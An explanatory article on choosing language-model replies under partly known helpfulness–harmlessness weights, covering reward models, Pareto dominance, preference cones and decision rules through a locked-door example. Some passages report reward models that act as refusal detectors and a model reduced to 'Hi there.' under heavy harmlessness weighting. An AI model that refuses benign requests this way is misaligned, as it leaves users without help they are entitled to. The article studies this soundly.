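# Choosing AI behaviour on several objectives when the trade-off weights are only partly known

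## Scoring answers on helpfulness and harmlessness, and what a weight does

Multi-objective alignment is research on training or steering language models, the systems behind chat assistants, towards several qualities at once. The usual pair is helpfulness, or how well a response does what the user asked, and harmlessness, or how well it avoids injury, crime and other damage. Many requests, such as one for a clear explanation of a tax form, involve no conflict between the two. When they do conflict, as they do on some requests, somebody has to decide how much of one quality to give up for a given gain in the other.

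A developer can trade helpfulness against harmlessness by giving each a weight, a number for how much it counts. But developers and users seldom know the right weights. A less demanding method needs only a set of acceptable weights, and discards any answer that another answer matches or beats under all of them. *Selective Ensemble Based on Preference-Directed Multi-Objective Bandits* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for choosing among whole models. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to training a language model on a user's own choices. Both methods need a separate score for each quality.

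### From a response to a score vector

The standard tool for scoring answers is a reward model, a language model with an extra component that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. If the model is trained only on judgements about harmlessness, that number is a harmlessness score. A developer who wants separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can train two reward models.

A helpfulness or harmlessness score can measure something cruder than its name suggests. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data, or on both. On XSTest, a safety test, the harmlessness-only models picked the right response 98.67% of the time when it was a refusal but only 5.76% of the time when it was an answer, so they were close to being refusal detectors. The models trained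 on both kinds of data did not fully combine the two skills. Of the test items that at least one of the models trained on a single kind got right, they got 57% right on the helpfulness tasks and 62% on the harmlessness tasks. The underlying language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to bigger reward models, but they are still a reason to keep the two scores separate.

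A developer can also give a capable language model a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have it grade each response on every criterion. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the judge model gives each criterion a 0 or a 1, and a weighted sum reduces the grades to one number. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so the reward is the share of criteria that the response meets. Equal weights can still favour one objective. A rubric with eight criteria on helpfulness and two on safety gives safety a total weight of 0.2, whether or not anybody intended that. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) criticises ordinary reward models and judges for collapsing several qualities into an "opaque scalar". A rubric avoids this as long as the developer keeps the separate grades.

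A response's score vector lists its separate scores in a fixed order. A higher score has to mean a better response on every objective, but raw scales often differ in direction. The judge in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) rates harm from 1, for a response that declines or redirects a harmful request, up to 5. Subtracting the rating from 5 and dividing by 4 gives a harmlessness score between 0 and 1. Part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from how the scale defines harm. A response with clearly harmful content that does not fully satisfy the user gets a 4, so on a harmful request, serving the user better raises the harm rating.

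### Learning from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a rater sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of the widely used HH-RLHF dataset, collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more *harmful* response, so these labels have to be reversed. *BeaverTails* (2023) had people rank the same responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

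Raters seem to give more consistent answers when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall verdict. A plausible reason is that a rater giving a single verdict has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and raters weigh them differently.

The Bradley–Terry model connects comparisons to scores. Write $r(y)$ for the score of response $y$. The chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

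$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit matters, though, because it depends on how consistent the raters are. If they are less consistent about harmlessness than about helpfulness, the harmlessness gaps come out smaller, and equal weights give harmlessness less influence. The weights therefore mean little until the developer has put the scores on comparable scales.

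*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to improve a language model's behaviour using comparisons between responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons. Over many trial responses, it then adjusts the language model towards those that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model.

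### Five replies and one weight

Suppose a user says they are locked out and asks how to open a front door without the key. The user may live there or be a burglar. The table lists five candidate replies with made-up scores between 0 and 1.

| Candidate | Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step-by-step instructions for picking and drilling common locks, with a list of tools | 0.90 | 0.20 |
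| B | How to slip the latch of a door that has merely swung shut, and nothing about bolts | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | A general account of why some locks open without a key, no steps, and advice to call a locksmith | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| D | No technique; how to reach a locksmith or the landlord, and what proof of address to have ready | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| E | No technique; a suggestion to try the windows, or else wait for somebody with a key | 0.35 | 0.80 |

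The common rule is to choose the reply with the highest weighted sum. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness, the value of a reply is

$$V = w \times \text{helpfulness} + (1 - w) \times \text{harmlessness}.$$

At $w = 0.6$, B is worth 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 and D is worth 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60, so B wins. At $w = 0.3$, B is worth 0.59 and D is worth 0.75, so D wins.

The weight $w$ sets an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. Moving from one reply to another that gains $g$ in helpfulness and loses $c$ in harmlessness raises the weighted score when $wg > (1-w)c$, that is, when $c$ is smaller than $g \times w/(1-w)$. A one-point gain in helpfulness can therefore offset a loss of up to one point of harmlessness at $w = 0.5$, and up to four points at $w = 0.8$. The rate is the same everywhere on the scale, so a fall in harmlessness from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the score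 exactly as much as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Treating these falls as equal is a substantive assumption about people's values, and it is easy to adopt without noticing.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example of how the weight affects a model's answers. When asked for an explicit sex scene between two adults, a model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one sentence. With a weight of 0.5, it also refused but offered to help write a romantic scene instead. For a request with no harmful intent, the two settings produced the same core advice in different tones.

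The standard approach sets the weight during training, so each weighting needs its own model. Zhou and colleagues train a series of models with $w$ ranging from 0 to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues against setting preferences this early. In his economic model, under certain conditions, building preferences into training erases distinctions that no later step can recover. He argues that when RLHF concentrates a model on one fixed weighting, the model becomes less flexible if objectives are uncertain or multiple. This is a theorem about a stylised setting, and Gans recommends building preferences into training when people find it too taxing to apply them afterwards.

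A developer who won't choose any weights can still use Pareto dominance to rule out candidates. One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Anyone who wants more of both qualities can safely drop a dominated candidate. In the table, D dominates E because it scores higher on both objectives (0.40 against 0.35, and 0.90 against 0.80). No other candidate is dominated, so A, B, C and D all remain, from the burglar's manual to the locksmith's phone number, and Pareto dominance gives no way to choose among them.

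The rule discards fewer candidates when the two scores conflict more. Suppose five candidates have independent helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no ties, and are sorted from most to least helpful. The candidate in place $k$ survives only if it is the most harmless of the first $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3, candidates survive. If the harmlessness ranking is the reverse of the helpfulness ranking, all five survive.

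### How strong the conflict is

Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness scores on responses from Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. The correlation was −0.51 on HH-RLHF data and −0.61 on SafeRLHF data, the set in which people rank the same responses for each quality.

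Those sizeable negative correlations are between the outputs of four reward models, which matched human labels 73% to 78% of the time. Independent random errors would pull a correlation towards zero, so the real conflict could be stronger than the figures suggest. A shared bias could instead make the conflict look stronger than it is. Fu and colleagues found that their helpfulness score tracked response length more and more closely as they selected for high scores, and a very short reply has little room for harm. In one of their extreme examples, with nine tenths of the weight on harmlessness, the model replied "Hi there.", which scored −2.34 for helpfulness and 1.91 for harmlessness.

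The correlation also depends on the prompts. Both datasets contain many requests that people wrote to provoke harmful responses, and helping with those is nearly the same as doing harm. A correlation across a whole dataset also may not hold among the replies to a single prompt, which a system has to choose between.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which response pairs to label. Among the pairs it selected from PKU-SafeRLHF data, helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in 50–60% of cases. The method tends to select such pairs, though, and reward models supplied the labels, so the share in a random sample is probably lower. On UltraFeedback, which rates four overlapping qualities (instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), at least two of them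 favoured different responses in 29–44% of the selected pairs. Leaving the conflicting pairs out of training lowered average reward in all nine settings tested.

Helpfulness and harmlessness seem to conflict much less in human judgements of medical answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' overall choices between two answers with their own ratings of each answer. In 5,162 comparisons, the chosen answer scored strictly worse on harmlessness only 4.0% of the time, and equal or worse 46.0% of the time. This suggests that steep trade-offs occur with particular kinds of request, and that a developer shouldn't assume one everywhere. It doesn't refute the negative correlations, because a clinician who picks an overall winner has presumably weighed safety already.

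### Saying less than an exact weight

Ma and colleagues argue that users can usually describe the trade-offs they would accept even when they cannot supply exact weights. The simplest description is a range, given as a minimum and maximum weight for helpfulness.

An ordering of the weights constrains them even less. "Harmlessness matters at least as much as helpfulness" allows any helpfulness weight from 0 to 0.5. This is much weaker than putting safety first, because a large gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a small loss of harmlessness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a safety-first rule as a baseline. The rule uses the helpfulness label only when both responses are harmless, and otherwise trains the model towards the harmless one, however unhelpful it is.

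A user's past comparisons can be used in place of a stated rule. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose earlier choices show that they will give up some clarity in code for a large enough gain in accuracy. Each such choice rules out some weights and leaves a set of possible ones. A method called Preference Orchestrator instead predicts one best weight for each prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that this prediction adapts to the prompt but is still a single point, with no region around it to show uncertainty.

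Suppose that, for the locked-out user, the developer accepts any helpfulness weight from 0.3 to 0.6, with the rest of the weight on harmlessness. At a helpfulness weight of 0.3, gaining one point of helpfulness justifies losing at most 0.43 points of harmlessness. At 0.6, it justifies losing at most 1.5 points. The ranking of B and D reverses within that range, at a weight of 0.5.

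## Which answers survive a set of weights

The developer in the locked-door example accepts any helpfulness weight from 0.3 to 0.6. They can discard a reply only if another reply does at least as well under every weight in that range and better under at least one. To establish this, they only need to compare the two replies at the ends of the range. This is a theorem, but it applies only if the scores are exact, the developer knows the limits of the range, and a weighted sum measures how good a reply is.

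### Why the two ends are enough

With the helpfulness weight written first, the ends of the range are the weight vectors (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). The five replies have these values at each end:

| Reply | Scores | Value at (0.3, 0.7) | Value at (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, picking and drilling locks | (0.90, 0.20) | 0.410 | 0.620 |
| B, slipping a latch | (0.80, 0.50) | 0.590 | 0.680 |
| C, general account, no steps | (0.60, 0.62) | 0.614 | 0.608 |
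| D, locksmith or landlord | (0.40, 0.90) | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| E, try the windows | (0.35, 0.80) | 0.665 | 0.530 |

At both ends of the range, B has a higher value than A and D has a higher value than E, which rules out A and E. B, C and D remain because the order of any two of them reverses from one end to the other. Pareto dominance had already ruled out E, so the range rules out only one more answer, A, the burglar's manual.

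Any weight inside the range is a blend of the two ends. A helpfulness weight of 0.5, for instance, is one third of 0.3 plus two thirds of 0.6, so a reply's value at 0.5 is one third of its value at 0.3 plus two thirds of its value at 0.6. If B has a higher value than A at both ends, it also has a higher value at every weight in between.

The general version needs a little notation. Subtract one candidate's score vector from another's and call the difference $x$. Let the matrix $W$ have the extreme acceptable weight vectors as its rows, so that $Wx$ lists the change in value under each of them. The preference cone is the set of differences for which none of these changes is negative:

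$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : Wx \ge 0\}.$$

(The script letter keeps the cone apart from reply C.) Every acceptable weight vector $w$ is a blend $\sum_k \lambda_k w_k$ of the rows $w_k$, where the shares $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. So

$$w \cdot x = \sum_k \lambda_k \,(w_k \cdot x),$$

and this can't be negative if every $w_k \cdot x$ is at least 0. In the other direction, each row is itself an acceptable weight vector, so one negative entry in $Wx$ is enough to keep $x$ out of the cone. The set is a cone because doubling a difference doubles every entry of $Wx$ and leaves the signs alone.

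For B against A, the difference is (−0.10, 0.30) and the changes in value at the two ends of the weight range are 0.18 and 0.06, so B dominates A. For D against C, the difference is (−0.20, 0.28) and the changes are 0.136 and −0.008, so C survives. If the developer had set the top of the range at 0.58 instead of 0.60, D would have eliminated C.

With three or more objectives, the weight set is a polygon or a many-sided solid whose corners are the rows of $W$. Ma and colleagues note that testing $K$ candidates against $M$ rows takes on the order of $MK^2$ comparisons of single numbers. The test also works on weight sets with gaps. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004), a survey of decision methods that use incomplete preferences, gives the example of a person who says only that cost is among the three most important attributes, which can leave such a set. A reply that dominates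 another at two weights also dominates it at any blend of them, so the test gives the same result as if the gaps were filled. A developer who accepted only the weights 0.3 and 0.6 would discard the same replies as one who accepted every weight from 0.3 to 0.6.

An option ruled out early also stays ruled out. Salo and Hämäläinen point out that if one option is worth at least as much as another under all the acceptable weights, narrowing the set of weights can't reverse that.

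### Where the rule came from

The rule is much older than language models. Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, worked out when partly known weights are enough to rank one option above another, and used the result to partially rank materials for containing nuclear waste. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, asked instead whether an option could be the best one under some set of values consistent with what the person has said. His example was a well-known study of where to site a nuclear facility.

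Later work addressed problems with too many options to list. Kaddani, Vanderpooten and colleagues (2017), in *Weighted sum model with partial preference information*, define the preferred options as those that survive under imprecise weights, and generate them with any standard multi-objective algorithm. Ordinary algorithms can probably do this because, as in the table of values, dominance under the weight set is Pareto dominance between the two value columns. A developer can therefore multiply every score vector by $W$ and give the results to software that does not handle weights. In machine learning, *FERERO* (2024) uses the same kind of cone, with a matrix written as $A$, to steer the training of models on several objectives.

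### Between Pareto dominance and a fixed weight

Ma and colleagues show that the two standard rules, Pareto dominance and the weighted sum, are special cases of the cone. If $W$ is the identity matrix, its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which put all the weight on helpfulness or all of it on harmlessness. Every possible weighting lies between those two, and $Wx \ge 0$ means that neither score falls, which is the condition for Pareto dominance, apart from ties. If $W$ has a single row, the developer has fixed the weights, and the best reply is the one with the highest weighted sum.

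On a graph of changes in helpfulness and harmlessness, the Pareto cone covers a quarter of the plane, or 90 degrees. A fixed weight gives a cone of 180 degrees, half the plane, and a weight known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.6 gives one of about 147 degrees. With a wider cone, more differences count as improvements, so more candidates are ruled out.

A wider cone is useful because Pareto dominance rules out few candidates when there are many objectives. For eight candidates with independent scores and no ties, the counting argument that gave 2.3 survivors out of five with two objectives gives 2.7. With five objectives, it gives 6.7. Zhang and colleagues use eight candidates and five objectives in their main experiments. Real scores for correctness, completeness and clarity are probably positively correlated, which would lower the figure, but a rule that keeps close to that many candidates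 leaves most of the choice unmade.

The definition of dominance by Ma and colleagues fails when candidates tie. Under it, one candidate dominates another whenever the difference between them lies in the cone, and the cone includes differences worth exactly zero. At a fixed helpfulness weight of 0.5, B and D are both worth 0.65 and the other three are worth less. B and D therefore dominate each other, and both dominate the other three, so no candidate survives. Two copies of the same reply would eliminate each other in the same way under any weights. In their tests on language models, Ma and colleagues use two rows for seven capabilities, so even two very different models can tie by having the same pair of values.

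Their theorems avoid the problem by assuming that every eliminated candidate has a surviving rival that is strictly better under every row. Code that implements the definition as written can still run into it. Zhang and colleagues fix the definition by adding the condition $Wx \neq 0$, which requires a nonzero difference in at least one row. B and D then both survive at 0.5. Rubrics that grade each criterion 0 or 1 need the corrected definition because they will often produce ties.

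### Starting from stated trades

People may find it easier to say which trades they would accept than to put limits on weights. A trade is a score difference, such as "0.7 more helpfulness for 0.3 less harmlessness". Each acceptable trade belongs in the preference cone, and a few of them can generate the whole cone.

Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, built a dominance test on this. They studied planning problems that mix decisions with chance events and have several objectives. Their decision maker states that some score vectors $u_i$ are at least as good as others $v_i$. Marinescu and colleagues then ask what follows from those statements, given that

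- more of any objective is never worse;
- a preference between two score vectors stays the same if both change by the same amount;
- it also stays the same if both are multiplied by the same positive number.

They prove that $u$ is at least as good as $v$ exactly when there are non-negative numbers $q_i$ for which

$$u - v \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,(u_i - v_i).$$

In words, the difference between $u$ and $v$ has to be at least as good, on every objective, as some combination of the stated trades, each scaled up or down. Finding suitable numbers $q_i$, or showing that none exist, is a linear programme, which standard software solves routinely. The result depends heavily on the last two assumptions. Together they mean that a trade somebody accepts once is acceptable from any starting point and at any size, which is the same constant exchange rate that a weighted sum imposes.

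The developer's range is easy to restate as trades. When the weights add up to 1, a helpfulness weight of at least 0.3 means that gaining 0.7 in helpfulness makes up for losing 0.3 in harmlessness. A helpfulness weight of at most 0.6 means that gaining 0.6 in harmlessness makes up for losing 0.4 in helpfulness. As score differences, these trades are (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.4, 0.6). B's difference from A is then

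$$(-0.10,\ 0.30) = 0.2 \times (0.7,\ -0.3) + 0.6 \times (-0.4,\ 0.6),$$

so B dominates A, as before. For D against C, the same calculation needs a negative amount of the first trade, about −0.03, so the test fails and C stays.

The two routes always give the same answer. If $x$ is a combination of acceptable trades, any weights consistent with the trades give $x$ a value of at least zero. If $x$ is not such a combination, a flat surface separates it from the cone, and the direction perpendicular to that surface is a weight vector that is consistent with every stated trade but gives $x$ a negative value. This second part is Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The weight vectors consistent with all the trades form the dual cone. *Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation with preferences over objectives* (2019) describes a cone that expresses an order of importance among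 objectives, both by inequalities and by generating vectors.

The cone grows when its dual, the set of allowed weights, shrinks. In *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Hamel and Kostner (2024) rank students by average mark and credit points earned, and restrict the weight on marks to between 70% and 80%. This restriction enlarges the cone, so students can more easily make up for a weak score on one criterion with a strong score on the other.

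A developer can easily enter a trade in $W$ where a weight vector belongs, and the result can be perverse. Suppose harmlessness matters at least as much as helpfulness. Written as an inequality on the weights, with helpfulness first, this has the coefficients (−1, 1), which also describe an acceptable trade of giving up one point of helpfulness to gain one point of harmlessness. The rows of $W$ should be the extreme weightings that satisfy the inequality, (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If the developer enters (−1, 1) as a row instead, helpfulness gets a negative weight, and a reply that becomes more helpful without becoming more harmful no longer counts as an improvement.

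Ma and colleagues enter preferences in this way. For legal document review, they want to allow a loss of multitasking ability in exchange for better reasoning, so one of their matrix's two rows has 1 for reasoning and −1 for multitasking. The other row ignores multitasking. If two models differ only in multitasking, the worse one dominates under this matrix. Some people do want less of a quality, but that is a different preference from being willing to accept less. Marinescu and colleagues prevent this mistake by always including the trades in which one objective improves and nothing gets worse. Zhang and colleagues generate their cone from a user's choices alone, so they have no such guarantee.

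### How much a few trades remove

Marinescu and colleagues illustrate the test with an oil prospector deciding whether to pay for a seismic test and whether to drill. The objectives are profit and environmental damage. Four policies survive Pareto dominance, with (profit, damage) of (22.5, 17.56), (20, 14.2), (11, 12.78) and (0, 0). The prospector then says they would drill if they knew the site held a moderate amount of oil, for a profit of 50 and damage of 12, which means accepting 0.24 units of damage per unit of profit. Moving from the third policy to the second adds 9 units of profit and 1.42 of damage, or only 0.16 units of damage per unit of profit, so the third policy is eliminated. Among the other three, every move to a higher-profit policy adds at least 0.7 units of damage per unit of profit, so all three remain.

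The reductions were very large on bigger problems. Marinescu and colleagues generated random problems with two objectives and five decisions, and solved them first with Pareto dominance alone, then with one random trade, then with two. The table gives the average number of surviving score vectors and, in brackets, the share of runs that finished within the time and memory limits.

| Chance variables | Pareto dominance only | One trade | Two trades |
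|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2,714 (9 of 10) | 243 (84 of 100) | 98 (94 of 100) |
| 25 | 2,344 (7 of 10) | 79 (61 of 100) | 33 (92 of 100) |
| 35 | 9,115 (2 of 10) | 190 (42 of 100) | 147 (83 of 100) |
| 45 | 7,596 (2 of 10) | 130 (42 of 100) | 86 (76 of 100) |
| 55 | 10,422 (4 of 10) | 268 (41 of 100) | 90 (76 of 100) |

One trade made the average 11 to 58 times smaller. With two trades, the median number of survivors was 1 or 2 at every size, nearly as few as a fixed weight would leave. The averages cover only the runs that finished, so the columns don't cover the same set of problems. The Pareto averages for 35 and 45 chance variables come from only two problems each.

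The two-trade condition matches a range of weights more closely, since one trade sets an upper limit on the exchange rate and the other sets a lower limit. In these experiments, the upper limit was between 1 and 10 times the lower one. In the locked-door example it is 3.5 times (1.5 against 0.43), so by that standard the random trades were not unrealistically precise. However, the scores were also random and did not come from replies like the five to the worried tenant. The gain is also smaller in absolute terms when the pool is small. In the example, the developer's range removes one of the four replies that Pareto dominance leaves.

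### Surviving without ever being the best

C survives because no single reply beats it across the whole range, but it is never the best reply. It is worth more than B only when the helpfulness weight is below 0.375, and more than D only when the weight is above about 0.583, so no weight makes it better than both. At 0.5, for example, B and D are each worth 0.65 and C is worth 0.61.

Hazen's question brings out the difference between undominated candidates and potentially optimal ones, which have the highest value under at least one acceptable weight. B, C and D are undominated, but only B and D are potentially optimal. Leaving ties aside, every potentially optimal candidate is undominated, but C shows that not every undominated candidate is potentially optimal.

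If the developer will learn the exact weight before choosing, perhaps from a slider that the user sets, C can be dropped, because B or D will be at least as good at any weight. If the developer has to choose without knowing the weight, C may be worth keeping. Its value never drops below 0.608 in the range, against 0.600 for D and 0.590 for B, so a developer using a cautious rule for the final pick could well choose it. Salo and Hämäläinen make the same point about a method called SMAA, which recommends the option most likely to come first. They call this a rather optimistic stance, because it passes over options that do reasonably well at every weight but never come first.

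### Dents in the front

On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, the four replies that survive Pareto dominance form a front from D at the top left to A at the bottom right. C, at (0.60, 0.62), is just below the straight line from D to B, which passes through (0.60, 0.70).

A weighted sum never selects C, because C lies in a dent between B and D. For any given weights, all points with the same weighted value lie on a straight line, and raising the value moves the line outwards. The best reply is the last one the line touches. Whatever its slope, the line passes C before it has passed both B and D. The same result follows from algebra. The midpoint of B and D, (0.60, 0.70), has a weighted value equal to the average of theirs. If harmlessness has any weight, that average is higher than C's value, so at least one of B and D must also have a higher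 value than C. If harmlessness has no weight, B has a higher value than C.

As the developer raises the helpfulness weight from 0 to 1, D wins up to 0.5, B wins from there to 0.75, and A wins after that. No weight produces a compromise between B and D. At 0.499 the user gets a locksmith's phone number, and at 0.501 they get instructions for slipping a latch. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-objective Optimization*, prove more generally that for almost every choice of positive weights, the weighted sum selects at most one score vector. With two objectives, the exceptions can be listed one by one, and here they are the ties at 0.5 and 0.75. They also warn that varying the weights may miss part of the front unless the problem has a suitable convex shape, with no dents.

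Rules that aren't weighted sums can pick a candidate in a dent. Hamel and Kostner rank each candidate by how many candidates, including itself, it matches or beats under its least favourable weighting. In one of their examples, three candidates on the front all have rank 1. Adding three poor candidates beneath the middle one, which sits in a dent, lifts it to rank 4. The rule's weakness is that poor candidates can decide which candidate comes first. Adding them near either of the other two candidates on the front would have put that one first instead. If a language model happened to produce many bad replies resembling C, they would make C rank higher.

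### Mixing answers at random

By tossing a fair coin between B and D, a system can achieve average scores of (0.60, 0.70), which none of the five replies has on its own. The coin toss has the same average helpfulness as C and 0.08 more harmlessness. Under the developer's range of weights, any mixture that gives B between 10% and 85% of the time, and D otherwise, dominates C.

An undominated candidate may still not be potentially optimal, because a mixture of other candidates can beat it under every acceptable weight even when no single candidate does. A candidate beaten this way is never the best, since at each weight at least one ingredient of the mixture does as well as the mixture itself. The converse also holds when the weight set has no gaps. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if a candidate is never the best, some fixed mixture of the others beats it under every acceptable weight.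 Leaving ties aside again, a potentially optimal candidate is therefore one that no single rival or mixture of rivals beats under every acceptable weight.

Allowing mixtures also fills in the dents. Van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025) prove in *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* that if the achievable score vectors form a solid with flat sides, every Pareto-optimal point has the highest weighted sum for some set of positive weights. The score vectors of all mixtures of a finite list of replies form such a solid. Some problems have no dents even without mixtures. Van Rossum and Dollevoet also show that when each person receives at most one object, such as a house or a school place, a Pareto-optimal assignment remains Pareto-optimal even against fractional assignments. Candidate replies lack this property, since C is Pareto-optimal among single replies but not against mixtures.

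Replacing C with a coin toss between B and D is justified only if averages are what matter. The coin toss scores (0.60, 0.70) on average, but half of users receive B, with a harmlessness of 0.50, and the other half receive D, with 0.90. The average describes the outcome well if a service answers thousands of similar requests, each reply is acceptable in itself, and the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. Accepting a weighted sum as a measure of single replies doesn't commit a person to judging by averages, and they may still refuse to treat an even chance of 0.50 or 0.90 as equal to a certain 0.70.

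The danger is clearest when a system mixes a different pair of replies, A and D. Suppose it gives A 40% of the time and D 60% of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.60, and its average harmlessness is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.62, exactly the same as C's scores. Any weight vector therefore gives the same weighted score to a system that always gives a general account with no steps and one that gives the lock-picking manual to two users in five.

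Users can also ask again. Someone who asks that system for the manual three times has a 78% chance of getting it at least once. The average harmlessness per reply, 0.62, therefore overstates the system's protection against a persistent burglar. Fixing the draw for each user would help if the system can recognise the user.

So a developer should check the individual replies before mixing them, and should discard C for losing to a mixture only if they are prepared to use that mixture. The same caution applies when the candidates are whole models, because a model's score is an average over many prompts, and a good average can include a few terrible replies.

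### What an all-harmlessness row does

A developer worried about harm might add the row (0, 1) to $W$. This row puts all the weight on harmlessness, so a candidate cannot dominate a less harmful one, however helpful it is.

Adding the row (0, 1) protects harmless replies but doesn't remove harmful ones. Consider a sixth reply, a bare refusal with made-up scores of 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness. Under the original range, D eliminates it because D is far more helpful and only slightly less harmless. If the developer adds the row, the acceptable helpfulness weights run from 0 to 0.6, and the refusal survives as the most harmless reply in the pool. A is still eliminated, but only because B is more harmless and also has a higher value at 0.6. If the range ran from 0 to 0.8, A would survive because it has the highest value at 0.8.

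Adding a row that isn't a blend of the existing ones always narrows the cone, because a dominating reply has to meet one more condition. The developer therefore discards either the same replies or fewer. With the repaired definition of dominance, at least one reply always survives, even if every candidate gives instructions for burglary.

To remove a reply for being too harmful, the developer needs a limit on the score itself. A minimum harmlessness of 0.4, for example, would exclude A whatever the other replies were. *FERERO* makes the same distinction between a relative preference, which the cone expresses, and an absolute one, which requires a constraint on the scores. We can't tell from the geometry whether people actually treat harmlessness as a hard limit, because that depends on human judgement.

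## Picking one of the surviving answers, with exact and noisy scores

The developer's range of weights leaves three possible replies to the locked-out user. B explains how to slip a latch, C gives a general account with no steps, and D explains how to reach a locksmith. The user needs one reply, so the system needs a second rule to choose among the three. Sensible rules pick different replies here, so choosing a rule settles part of the trade-off that the developer left open.

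### Worst-case value, regret and the middle weight

The most cautious rule finds each reply's lowest value anywhere in the range and picks the reply whose lowest value is highest. If $r(i)$ is the score vector of reply $i$ and $w_1, \dots, w_M$ are the rows of $W$, the worst-case value of reply $i$ is

$$\min_k \; w_k \cdot r(i).$$

As with dominance, only the ends of the range matter.

Minimax regret looks at missed opportunities instead. A reply's regret at a given weight is how far its value falls short of the best reply's value at that weight. The rule picks the reply whose largest regret,

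$$\max_k \Big[ \max_j \, w_k \cdot r(j) \;-\; w_k \cdot r(i) \Big],$$

is smallest. The ends are enough here too. Plotted against the weight, the best available value is the upper edge of several straight lines, so it curves upwards or stays straight. Subtracting one reply's straight line doesn't change that, and such a curve peaks at an end.

A developer could also use the middle of the range, (0.45, 0.55). This is the same as treating every weight in the range as equally likely and choosing the reply with the highest average value. *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multi-Objective Optimization Models and Reformulations* (2010) optimises the worst-case weighted sum over a region of weights, and separately treats the weights as random.

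| Reply | Worst-case value | Largest regret | Value at (0.45, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, slipping a latch | 0.590 | 0.160 | 0.635 |
| C, general account, no steps | 0.608 | 0.136 | 0.611 |
| D, locksmith or landlord | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.675 |

The worst-case rule picks C, and the other two pick D. C's worst case, at a helpfulness weight of 0.6, is only 0.008 better than D's. At a weight of 0.3, C is worth 0.136 less than D, but the worst-case rule ignores that difference. The Hurwicz rule is a compromise that blends each reply's worst and best values, and it ranks C above D only if the worst value counts for more than 94% of the blend.

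The worst-case rule has also picked a reply that is not the best at any acceptable weight. That can be a reasonable hedge if one weight is right and the developer doesn't know which. If the developer instead considers every weight in the range equally acceptable, there is nothing to hedge against, and there seems to be little reason to send a reply that is not the best at any of them.

Decision theorists have compared similar rules for choices with uncertain probabilities, where a set of probability distributions replaces the weight set and an option's payoffs in different circumstances replace its scores. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast the worst-case rule with maximality, which keeps the undominated options, and E-admissibility, which keeps the potentially optimal ones. All three agree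 when the set contains a single distribution. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, uses a small numerical example to show how these and other rules differ. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) point out that a rule allowed to return several options may return all of them, so a system that must act also needs a way to pick one.

### Units and rival replies

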